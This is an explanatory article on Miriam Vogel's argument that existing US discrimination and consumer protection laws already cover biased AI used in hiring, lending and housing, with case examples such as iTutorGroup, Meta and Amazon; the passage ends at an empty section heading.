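# Miriam Vogel's argument that AI bias is a legal liability under existing law

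## Vogel's claim and the American laws it relies on

Employers, lenders and landlords in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications and recommend whom to accept. Some of these systems show AI bias, a tendency to produce worse results for some groups of people without good reason. The bias often comes from the data, because a system that learns from a company's past decisions can also learn the discrimination in them. Miriam Vogel, a lawyer who leads the nonprofit EqualAI, argues that American civil rights, employment and consumer protection laws already apply to companies that use AI, and that biased systems expose those companies to lawsuits. She disagrees with the many business people who conclude that AI is unregulated because Congress has written few laws specifically for it.

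In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, Vogel rejected the idea that AI is "lawless", saying "That's just not true." In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI as unregulated* (2025), Vogel called existing laws "equally applicable in the AI space". *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?*, a 2024 law review article by Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues, words the claim most carefully, stating that using AI "does not preclude, and could at times invite, legal liability".

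The argument behind these statements has four steps:

1. The law governs the decision, whatever tool produced it.
2. Some statutes require no proof that anyone meant to discriminate.
3. A company that buys its tool from a vendor remains responsible for what it does with the tool.
4. Testing a system and documenting the results is therefore a legal precaution as well as an ethical one.

### Vogel, EqualAI and the advisory committee

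Vogel worked on older kinds of bias before turning to AI. In *Testimony of Miriam Vogel*, Vogel (2021) told a House task force about a career that included practicing law inside and outside government, leading President Obama's Equal Pay Task Force, and working on a Justice Department effort to train federal law enforcement officers about implicit bias, meaning unconscious stereotyping. The testimony treated biased AI as an old problem that had moved to a new technology and could now do harm on a larger scale. If that is right, the existing remedies for bias should also apply to AI, and Vogel's legal argument follows from that.

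EqualAI's early supporters included Arianna Huffington, Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales and Robert LoCascio, then head of the chatbot company LivePerson, according to GeekWire. The organisation now trains executives and lawyers, sells no AI, and promotes what Vogel calls responsible AI governance, meaning a company's standing arrangements to test and document its AI systems and assign responsibility for them. Vogel calls such governance "a legal and business imperative" in EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), which also invites readers to enrol in EqualAI's certification programme and become members. EqualAI thus has an interest in companies taking the legal risk seriously, but her claim can be checked against the statutes.

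Vogel also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president on AI. The committee first met in May 2022, and in Brookings' panel discussion *The Future of AI* (2023), Vogel said its members' term was three years. An official agenda for 28 January 2025 still lists Vogel as chair. Tech Brew used the title as late as September 2025, but a D.C. Bar speaker biography calls Vogel a former chair, which fits a three-year term. The committee formally still exists, but its page listed no scheduled meetings when NIST, the federal standards institute that supports it, updated the page in July 2026. Nominations were open, and the names of current members were available only on request.

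### Discrimination with and without intent

The first step of the argument is easy to defend when a civil rights statute covers the decision. These laws forbid employers, lenders and landlords to discriminate, with no exception for decisions that a computer recommends. Vogel said at the Brookings event that the Americans with Disabilities Act applies equally to human decisions and those based on AI.

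The second step depends on the distinction between two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic protected by law, such as race, sex, age or disability. An example is an employer who accepts applications from everyone but hires only white people. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, whatever the employer's motive.

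The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Those requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now runs in three stages:

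- **Statistical disparity.** The applicant or worker identifies an employment practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
- **The employer's defence.** The employer must prove that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
- **A less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the other side can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

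Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* illustrates the sequence with a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men. The warehouse defends the rule by saying that its staff move heavy boxes all day. If a rejected applicant then shows that most packages weigh under 25 pounds, or that machines can lift them, the warehouse can lose even if it never intended to exclude women.

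Disparate impact matters more for AI than disparate treatment, because few companies set out to build a discriminatory system. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) adds that trade secrecy and technical complexity can make it nearly impossible to discover whether an algorithm treats people differently because of who they are. A disparate impact case can start from the algorithm's results instead. But the Brookings commentary argues that a résumé screener that learns to mark down signs that an applicant is a woman commits disparate treatment, even if its makers never expected it to. It also suggests that a court might infer intent when a company knows its system causes disparities and keeps using it.

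### An invented hiring case

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and that its AI screening tool advances 300 of the men and 180 of the women to an interview. The figures are invented. The men's pass rate is 30 percent and the women's is 18 percent, so the ratio between them is:

18 ÷ 30 = 0.6

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a selection practice when one group's pass rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. To avoid the flag in this case, the tool would have to pass 240 women (24 percent), 60 more than it did.

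That result is evidence of a disparity but does not yet amount to a violation. One reason is that a low ratio can arise by chance in a small sample. If a tool advanced three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio would be 0.67, again below four-fifths, but advancing one more woman would close the gap. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the gap is about six standard deviations and courts have often treated two or three as meaningful. The rule can also miss disparities, so a company that checks only the four-fifths ratio can be falsely reassured. Pass rates of 30 and 25 percent satisfy the rule, yet among 10,000 men and 10,000 women that difference would almost certainly not be due to chance.

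The other reason is that the employer has not yet defended the tool. A tool might award points for unbroken employment over the past five years, and women in the applicant pool might more often have taken time out to care for children. The company could defend the tool with a study showing that those points predict performance in the job being filled. It would not be enough to say that the software is efficient or that its vendor calls it accurate. If the study held up, the women could propose a version of the tool that ignores career gaps and predicts performance just as well. The company could be held liable if it refused to switch.

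Title VII normally requires a plaintiff to identify the particular practice that causes the harm, which is difficult for an applicant who cannot see how the tool works. However, the statute allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and this exception could decide a case about an opaque scoring system. A worker who wins on disparate impact under Title VII can obtain back pay and a court order, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

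### Buying a tool, and testing it

Most companies that screen applicants with AI buy the software from developers, which build or sell AI systems. These companies are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own decisions. Vogel told Pondering AI that "the user is the one who will be found liable," although many deployers assume any liability belongs to the technology company.

This is sound for deployers. Title VII attaches impact liability to an employer that "uses" a harmful employment practice, and an employer can use a practice it bought. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, took the same position in guidance in 2023. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported that the guidance covered employers that rely on a selection procedure administered by an agent. The EEOC has since rescinded its AI guidance,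 according to HR Dive. However, guidance only interprets a statute, and the text of Title VII has not changed. A contract may let the employer recover money from the vendor afterwards, but it does not remove the applicant's claim against the employer.

Vogel's statement is weaker on who else might be liable. In the same interview, Vogel said that the EEOC did not see civil rights laws as applying in the same way to the big technology companies, except in their own internal use of AI. Yet Title VII also covers employment agencies and agents of employers, so the developer of a tool can be responsible as well as the company using it. The software company Workday, for example, has had to defend a lawsuit over its applicant screening tools.

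Vogel recommends that companies put a named person in charge and record what they tested, when, for which uses and for which groups of people. In an impact case, these records can help an employer show that a tool measures something relevant to the job and that the employer looked for less harmful alternatives. In Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, Vogel says that strong governance "serves as the best defense" as litigation grows. This is a little overstated, because Title VII gives no immunity to a company with good procedures, and a well-documented tool can still fail at any of the three stages.

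Many companies have not started testing. Vogel tells those that say they use no AI to ask their human resources teams, and reports that they find some "100% of the time". This is anecdotal evidence from her own clients, but a survey of directors quoted in EqualAI's playbook offers some support. It found that only 23 percent of boards had audited where their company was using AI.

Testing also carries legal risk. A company that finds a disparity and does nothing creates a record that it knew, but a company that responds by changing results according to race or sex may commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed Black candidates. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. *Developments in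 the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, examines whether rules that judge AI by its outputs are lawful under that decision. The Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test, before anyone takes it. The legal case for testing is therefore strongest before deployment, when a company can still change the tool without taking a result away from anyone.

### The statutes and who can enforce them

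Vogel's argument draws on many areas of law, including contracts and privacy. For biased decisions about people, it relies mainly on seven federal statutes.

| Law | What it forbids | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC; the EEOC; the Justice Department against state and local governments |
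| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment discrimination against people aged 40 or over | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge; the EEOC |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability discrimination in employment, public services and businesses open to the public | Affected people, after filing a charge in employment cases; the EEOC; the Justice Department |
| Fair Housing Act | Discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes | Affected people, directly in court; the Justice Department, including on referral from the housing department |
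| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Discrimination in any part of a credit transaction | Credit applicants; the Justice Department and financial regulators |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Misuse of consumer reports, careless inaccuracy in them, and failure to give required notices | Consumers, for most violations; federal agencies and states |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal agencies only, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

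These laws do not all work like Title VII. The Fair Credit Reporting Act matters because background checks and tenant scores often feed automated decisions, but it is not a discrimination law. A person can use the disability statute to challenge a test that screens out people with a particular disability, without first gathering statistics on thousands of applicants. The age statute gives employers an easier defence, that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that it lets employees but not job applicants bring impact claims, which seriously limits its use against hiring tools. The Supreme Court upheld impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 by five votes to four, and it has not settled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

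Section 5 is the only law in the table that private citizens cannot sue under at all. Someone misled by a company about its AI can complain to the FTC, and many states have similar laws that do allow private suits. Most courts have also held that consumers cannot sue a lender under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for failing to send the required notice after a refusal based on a credit report. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which is not in the table, covers schools, hospitals and other recipients of federal money, but since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling only the government has been able to enforce its rules on disparate impact.

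Where an agency and an applicant can both bring a case, the agency can get evidence more easily. The EEOC can investigate without waiting for a complaint and demand an employer's records for every applicant. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, may not know that software was involved, and usually gets access to the company's data only after a judge lets the case proceed. But an agency can stop bringing a type of case when its leadership changes, as federal agencies have done with disparate impact since 2025. Applicants can still sue under Title VII unless Congress or the courts take away that right.

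## 2021 to 2023: from requests to Congress to warnings to companies

In October 2021 Vogel asked Congress to clarify that employment discrimination laws apply to AI. By the summer of 2023 her legal argument was firmer, and she was warning companies that those laws already bound them. Congress had not amended the laws in the meantime, but four federal agencies had promised to enforce them against companies that use AI.

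### The 2021 testimony

On 13 October 2021, Vogel and four other witnesses spoke at an online hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. In written testimony, she argued that bias can enter an AI system wherever people shape it, from the choice of problem through design and data collection to testing. One of her examples was mortgage algorithms that rely on proxies for race and class, which are data that indirectly reveal those traits. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who audits algorithms, gave ZIP codes as an example in the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022). Residential segregation makes a ZIP code a proxy for race, so a lender can discriminate by race without recording applicants' race.

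Vogel also said that companies using AI for hiring, lending or health care decisions were now effectively AI companies, whether or not they realised it. She compared them to companies in the early years of cybersecurity. Two decades earlier, most companies had no plan for attacks on their networks, but now they widely accept that they need one. She expected the same change to happen with AI governance.

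The comparison is imperfect because a company that suffers a data breach usually bears some of the cost itself, while the harm from a biased hiring tool falls mainly on rejected applicants. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, said at the same hearing that companies had no significant incentive to build ethics into development, because a competitor might reach the market faster. Legal liability could supply that incentive, but only if companies expect someone to sue or investigate.

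Vogel offered companies a framework with five parts, and attached requests to Congress to each of them.

| Part of the EqualAI framework | What it involves | What Vogel asked of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in the pipeline | Training a broader range of people to build AI | Money for coding teachers and for research on ethical AI |
| Hire and promote with your values | Training managers about implicit bias, keeping people involved in decisions, and rechecking hiring tools | A clarification that employment discrimination laws apply equally to AI recommendations |
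| Evaluate your data | Finding out whom the data leave out, and telling users | Disclosure standards for datasets, similar to nutrition labels |
| Test your AI | Testing on a schedule, recording the findings and naming a responsible person | Collection of companies' governance plans through routine filings with regulators |
| Redefine the team | Having under-represented groups test a product before release | The same practices in the government's own AI projects and purchases |

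This is mostly a guide to management and staffing. It sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups, so a company could follow all five parts and still lose a disparate impact case.

### How certain Vogel was about the law

The request to clarify employment law suggests some doubt about whether it already covers AI. But in the spoken version of her testimony, Vogel asked Congress to "reinforce the applicability" of discrimination laws to decisions made with AI, which assumes that they apply. On lending, the written version recommends that financial companies evaluate data carefully to avoid violating existing statutes, which makes sense only if those statutes already cover AI.

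Vogel was less confident that the laws were sufficient. She called the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "critical, albeit imperfect" safeguards, and urged Congress to make sure automation did not erode them. She also supported a legal requirement, which no federal discrimination statute contains, that AI used in important decisions be auditable. Outsiders would test a system by submitting real or invented cases, and the public would have access to the results of regular external audits.

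Vogel was more tentative in 2021 than in her later message, reported by Tech Brew, that it is a mistake to think of AI as unregulated. The two positions are compatible, and her emphasis changed more than her view of the law. In 2021, existing law was one item on a long list that also included retraining workers and supporting a White House proposal for an AI bill of rights. Her emphasis changed partly because she was first addressing Congress, which can change the law, and later companies, which can only comply with it.

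The agencies had also said much less by then. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the EEOC launched its AI initiative only in 2021. It issued its first guidance on AI, which covered disability law, in May 2022, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*.

Some lawmakers wanted more than a clarification. *AI Users Beware* (Hummel and Talcott, 2023) describes a Senate bill from December 2022 that would have created liability for organisations using AI in decisions that affect civil rights, but it did not become law. Hummel and Talcott, who are lawyers, also warned that biased tools could already create liability for the businesses using them. The bill is weak evidence that no such liability existed, because legislators often write bills to settle a disputed point or add remedies.

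### What the hearing said about existing law

Bill Foster, the task force's chairman, asked whether AI should meet a higher standard than people do. He observed that most of the witnesses wanted diverse training data, yet nobody had considered requiring a bank officer to have friends of different races. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade group for business software companies, replied that discrimination by an AI system should be just as illegal as discrimination by a person. Cooper's answer is closer to Vogel's later claim than anything she said that day. Vogel told Foster, "honestly, we don't know," but she was talking about how well AI performs compared with people, not about discrimination law.

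Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, speaking in a personal capacity, reported a similar pattern in financial regulation. He and a colleague had reviewed 19 policy documents on AI from regulators and international bodies. They found that existing standards for traditional financial models could also govern AI, but that regulators might need to clarify their expectations on fairness and ethics.

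The members also asked how anyone would detect a violation. Anthony Gonzalez, the senior Republican, suggested looking at a system's outputs instead of its inner workings. Vogel wanted a balance of both but said testing outputs was very important. Testing outputs suits a disparate impact case, which begins with results. Sean Casten, a Democrat who had once built an algorithm to predict a utility's revenue, said he had no idea how it worked and doubted that anyone could audit a very complex model. The transcript attributes to Vogel a reply about the need to "enforce real-world laws inside algorithms," but the wording is so close to Broussard's testimony that the attribution may be a mistake.

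Jake Auchincloss, another Democrat, raised the use of software that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment or without a college degree, even for jobs that do not need one. Such filters are obvious candidates for a disparate impact claim under Title VII, but neither of the two witnesses who answered mentioned the statute. Broussard recommended a colleague's journalism, and Cooper recommended documented impact assessments. Auchincloss then turned to Facebook and said Congress should "hold companies liable for the algorithms that they choose to use." Participants widely agreed that the same rules should apply to people and machines, but they hardly discussed which statutes already achieved that or how a rejected applicant would use them.

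### The joint statement of April 2023

On 25 April 2023, the leaders of four federal agencies wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices." Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) came from the EEOC, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and other financial services. In the accompanying CFPB press release (2023), FTC chair Lina Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The four officials also promised to monitor how companies develop and use these systems, and to enforce the law vigorously whether or not a violation involved new technology.

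The agencies supported this with positions they had already taken:

- The CFPB had told lenders in 2022 that they could not excuse a failure to explain a refusal of credit by saying that their algorithm was too complex.
- The Justice Department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant screening by algorithm.
- The EEOC had published its guidance on AI and disability law.
- The FTC had warned that using a tool with discriminatory effects could violate the FTC Act, and in cases about improperly collected data it had made companies destroy the algorithms they trained on it.

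In its press release, the CFPB also cited its 2022 conclusion that digital marketers who use algorithms to choose which customers see a financial product are typically service providers under consumer finance law, and that it could hold them accountable for violations. In consumer finance, at least, a supplier cannot assume that only the company that hired it is liable.

The joint statement created no new law. It ends with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations and "is not enforceable." To bind companies, an agency normally has to propose a rule, take public comments and stay within the powers that Congress gave it. The EEOC cannot make binding rules about what Title VII forbids. Ignoring the joint statement is not in itself illegal, and a rejected applicant cannot use the statement to force an investigation. It also did not commit the agencies to a number of cases, a budget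 or a deadline.

The statement was still useful to companies, which could learn from it how the agencies read the law and where they intended to look. But courts decide whether an agency has read a statute correctly, and the promise did not bind the agencies' later leaders.

President Biden's appointees and at least one of President Trump's shared the agencies' reading. Keith Sonderling, an EEOC commissioner appointed by Trump, told a meeting of the conservative Federalist Society that companies could not defend a discriminatory outcome by saying a computer had produced it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring learned by artificial intelligence*.

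### Vogel's warnings to companies

Vogel spoke at Brookings the day after the four agencies' joint statement. She gave companies four reasons to care about trustworthy AI: employees who do not want to work on harmful systems, the risk of litigation, a wider customer base, and public trust in the brand. As evidence of the legal risk, she cited a statement by the EEOC and the Justice Department from "last year," probably their 2022 warning about disability law rather than the joint statement.

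Later in the discussion, Vogel proposed that policymakers first identify which questions existing law already answers, then make those answers clear, and then write rules for the remaining questions. Besides discrimination, her examples covered product liability and contract questions, such as whether an AI system's failure counts as a material breach. She was less specific when a student asked how anyone would enforce the rules. She said that the enforcement agencies needed enough resources and people in their leadership posts, and that this was one of the few things the advisory committee had agreed on in its first year.

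Vogel's message to companies was blunter at a press conference on 26 July 2023, where she appeared with Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms, and Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS, who sat on EqualAI's board. *AI tools could leave companies liable for anti-bias missteps* (2023), a Computerworld article, reported O'Neil as saying that legal liability would be a bigger problem for companies that use AI than for those that supply it. The article runs O'Neil's and Vogel's quotations together, so the most direct warning, "You're liable either way," could be from either of them.

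Vogel told companies to watch for "all the regular liabilities" that come with any innovation, and to negotiate with suppliers over who would pay if something went wrong. She also recommended routine audits, because AI systems keep changing after a company first tests them. O'Neil's business, ORCAA, sells such audits, and Broussard, who had recommended them to Congress in 2021, also worked with it. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence that audits reduce discrimination, which neither event provided, but it does not make the advice wrong.

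Vogel gave the fullest account of her view that year in a podcast with Tammy Haddad. The transcript, Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), is dated 18 August, and the network released the episode three days later as *The Washington AI Trailblazer* (2023). Vogel said that the Justice Department would enforce civil rights laws whether or not a company intended or knew of a discriminatory result. Her example was voice recognition software that cannot understand an applicant with a speech impediment, which might violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The example suits that act, but her wording was too broad, since some of the laws the department enforces require proof of intent.

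By 2023 Vogel was confident that existing laws applied to AI, but in the same interview she was openly unsure how judges would apply them. She said that judges without training in AI were reaching conflicting results, which made it hard for companies to know what to do. She also thought that AI litigation had increased about a hundredfold in a year, but gave no source or count. She has kept her reservation about the courts, telling Pondering AI that "we need more clarity" on some novel questions.

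### The dispute over new rules

Opponents of AI regulation also argue that existing law covers AI. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, published a one-page list matching possible harms from AI with the laws and agencies that address them. The group concluded that the government can protect people "without passing burdensome new regulations."

The list does not adequately support that conclusion. The only federal agency it names for bias in hiring, lending and housing is the EEOC, which has no authority over lending or housing. It names the US Sentencing Commission for bias in policing and sentencing, but the Commission writes guidelines for federal judges and does not investigate police forces. Better examples were available, including the Fair Housing Act and the agencies that enforce it. Even a complete list, though, would show only that the laws exist, not that a person harmed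 by a hidden algorithm can use them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to the joint statement with a more careful argument. Hodan Omaar of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation agreed that the agencies needed no new discrimination laws for AI, but worried that they would pursue automated decisions more eagerly than human ones and neglect the causes of unfairness. Omaar's example was bail software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Many people want to ban it, but a ban would leave in place a system in which going home before trial depends on having money.

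Vogel agrees with both groups that existing law applies, but she does not think this makes further safeguards unnecessary. Her main reason is that people outside a company usually cannot see how its AI reaches a decision. Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat on the task force, had made the same point at the 2021 hearing, warning that AI could make lending discrimination even harder to prove. A mandatory audit could find such discrimination without waiting for a complaint.

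Omaar's demand for equal treatment is compatible with such audits, because the law can hold people and software to the same standard even if they are checked differently. Researchers have long tested human recruiters by sending them matched applications from invented candidates, and Vogel's proposal would test algorithms in much the same way. One biased tool can also affect every applicant to every company that uses it, which is a good reason to test the tool before testing any individual recruiter.

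There are stronger objections to mandatory audits. Gonzalez argued at the hearing that heavy regulation protects established companies, because start-ups cannot afford to comply. It is also unclear what a system would have to do to pass an audit. Broussard mentioned software that checks algorithms against 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and Foster wondered which she would choose. Some of these definitions conflict, so a lender's algorithm can satisfy one and fail another on the same data. An audit law would have to specify which definition to use, and the existing discrimination statutes do not.

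## 2024: the law review article and the cases behind it

In September 2024, New York University's Journal of Legislation and Public Policy published *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?*, the fullest statement of Vogel's argument. She wrote it with Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security; Jim Wiley, EqualAI's legal director; and Rebecca Kahn, a law student who had worked at EqualAI. They make a good case that existing law covers biased AI. Their examples are weaker evidence that a company will be liable for bias its system learned from data, because none of the main ones ended in a court ruling on that question.

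The article is about 100 pages long and introduces lawyers and executives to the legal risks of building, buying or using AI. Its authors say it is neither an exhaustive analysis nor a complete list of the laws that apply. It has chapters on privacy, intellectual property such as copyright, and contracts, as well as discrimination. Vogel acknowledged to Tech Brew that cases applying these laws to AI "have only started to be brought and litigated."

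In Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (2024), Vogel extended her warning about liability to companies that use generative AI. She said employees often use AI that their employer never bought or approved, and called this some of the AI "most rife with discrimination." Axios presented the article as a warning about generative AI, but the article's main examples of bias involve other software, such as advertising algorithms and résumé screeners.

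Vogel and her co-authors cite a Stanford count of more than 100 AI-related legal cases in the United States in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016. In 2023, Vogel had estimated a much faster rise, a hundredfold in one year. The count also includes contract, copyright and other disputes, so it does not measure how often people sue over bias.

The authors expect courts to resolve most questions about AI liability under existing laws, but they also write that new regulations "will indeed be necessary." They cite an American Bar Association resolution for the principle that nobody can shift legal responsibility to an algorithm. The resolution states the association's policy and does not bind courts, so the argument depends on the statutes themselves.

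### The argument in each area of law

On hiring, the article relies heavily on EEOC guidance. The agency's *Select Issues* (2023) applied its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule, to algorithmic tools, including those employers buy from vendors. The EEOC issued it as technical assistance on the chair's approval, so a later chair could withdraw it just as easily. Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray, lawyers at the employment firm Littler, pointed out that the document did not address intentional discrimination.

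The EEOC and the Justice Department had issued guidance on disability a year earlier, in May 2022. They warned that an employer can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act if its tool, even one that another company designed, "screens out" disabled people, intentionally or not. This happens when a disability lowers an applicant's score or stops the applicant from passing, even though that person could do the job with a reasonable adjustment. Vogel and her co-authors give two examples:

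- A chatbot rejects applicants with long gaps in their employment, and one applicant's gap was due to a disability.
- Video interview software looks for patterns in speech and facial expressions, and gives a low score to an applicant with a speech impediment.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. The CFPB warned lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this requirement. A lender that can say only that an applicant's score was too low has broken the law, even if its model treats everyone fairly.

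This duty is less useful against bias itself. A lender can truthfully cite high debts and a short credit history without revealing that its model refuses Black applicants more often. Vogel and her co-authors quote FTC guidance that the act forbids a biased algorithm that "results in credit discrimination." That wording suggests that unequal results alone can violate the act, a question the Supreme Court has not decided.

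Under consumer protection law, the FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives its customers if it exaggerates what its AI can do or falsely advertises it as unbiased. Using or selling a biased tool can be unfair if the tool causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the tool's benefits do not outweigh.

The article's three main examples of FTC action do not involve unequal results. The agency accused Facebook and the photo service Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition, and it demanded information from OpenAI about its products and data handling. A better example is the FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the agency, Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year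 ban on using the technology for surveillance.

### Four examples of discrimination

In some of the article's best-known examples, a person wrote a discriminatory rule and software carried it out, while in others a system learned the bias from data. The second kind is the harder problem for the law.

| Example | Where the bias came from | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | A written rule that rejected older applicants, according to the EEOC | Settlement for $365,000 |
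| Meta's housing advertisements | Targeting options that people designed, and algorithms that learned from user data, according to the Justice Department | Settlement with a $115,054 penalty and changes to the system |
| 16 employers | Job advertisements that excluded non-citizens | Settlements totalling $832,944 |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Patterns learned from past résumés | No claim |

**iTutorGroup** hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) accused it of programming its software to reject women 55 or older and men 60 or older. The software rejected one woman who gave her real birth date, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a more recent birth date, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

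A person must have chosen the ages, so this is not learned bias. Claims Journal's *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC's First Bias Lawsuit Involving AI Software* (2023) described the software as powered by AI, but the law firm Akin noted that the EEOC's claims appeared to concern programmed automation. The case began with the applicant's complaint, and the EEOC's chair called it an example of why the agency had launched its AI initiative. Vogel and her co-authors write instead that the initiative led to the lawsuit.

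iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. The EEOC (2023) announced that the company would pay $365,000, which is less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 applicants, and accept at least five years of monitoring. A judge approved the settlement without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The parties had planned to deal first with whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, and they settled before exchanging evidence about the rejected applicants.

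**Meta.** The case against Facebook's owner comes closest to learned bias. In June 2022 the Justice Department challenged three parts of Facebook's system for housing advertisements:

- Targeting options let advertisers decide who was eligible to see an advertisement by race, sex and other protected characteristics.
- A tool called Lookalike Audience used machine learning to find users who resembled a group the advertiser had chosen.
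- The delivery system used machine learning to select which eligible users would actually see the advertisement.

The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed Black users housing in mostly Black ZIP codes and white users housing in mostly white ZIP codes, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey.

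The government alleged that Meta let its algorithms use race and sex directly, so it could claim disparate treatment as well as disparate impact. Many plaintiffs will lack that advantage. A system that never receives a person's race but infers it from other data would be harder to challenge. The case also did not test deployers' liability, because the government sued the company that built the advertising system, not the landlords who used it.

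Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. The parties announced a settlement on the day the government sued. The penalty was the highest the Fair Housing Act allowed, but it was tiny for a company of Meta's size, and the required changes mattered more. Meta stopped using the Lookalike tool for housing ads and built a system to reduce racial and other differences between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it. The Justice Department said the court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 2026.

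Vogel and her co-authors write that the 16 employers used "recruitment algorithms" that discriminated against non-citizens. The Justice Department described a simpler practice, in which the employers posted jobs on Georgia Tech's recruiting platform that were open only to US citizens, unlawfully excluding groups such as permanent residents. The department called these advertisements "facially discriminatory," meaning that the wording itself discriminated.

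The department seems to have charged employers by the advertisement. Seven employers paid $4,144 each, and KPMG's penalty of $306,656 was exactly 74 times as much. The department said that one employer had posted 74 discriminatory advertisements.

Software played some part in these cases. Georgia Tech had routinely let employers block certain students from applying. When the university later agreed to pay $500,000 over its role, the Justice Department connected the case to automated platforms with unlawful filters and to the agencies' joint statement on AI. But an employer that sets a filter is still applying a written rule, so these settlements are not evidence about bias that software learns from data.

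Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the clearest example of learned bias, but it did not lead to a legal claim. The company began building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The tool was trained on ten years of résumés, and because most successful applicants had been men, it learned to rate women lower.

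Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and made the tool treat the terms it had penalised as neutral. The company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool would not find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Vogel and her co-authors date the decision to 2018, when the story became public, and praise Amazon's "prudent judgment" in stopping before deployment. Amazon also had a practical reason to stop. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reported that the tool was returning results almost at random. The tool may also have had some use, since Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations, although Amazon said that they never used it to evaluate candidates.

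No court in these cases held a private company liable for bias that its system had learned. The article cites rulings against opaque algorithms, but those cases involved public bodies and due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. For example, a federal judge ruled against West Virginia after the state used an algorithm to cut people's Medicaid benefits without telling them what standards the algorithm applied. Private employers and lenders do not owe applicants constitutional due process. The article also mentions the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, which was still undecided.

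Companies often settle before a judge decides, so the lack of a ruling on learned bias does not mean that the law exempts it. But the examples are much stronger evidence for Vogel's claim that the law applies to automated decisions than for any estimate of how likely a company is to lose a case about learned bias.

### Correlations and the reason for a decision

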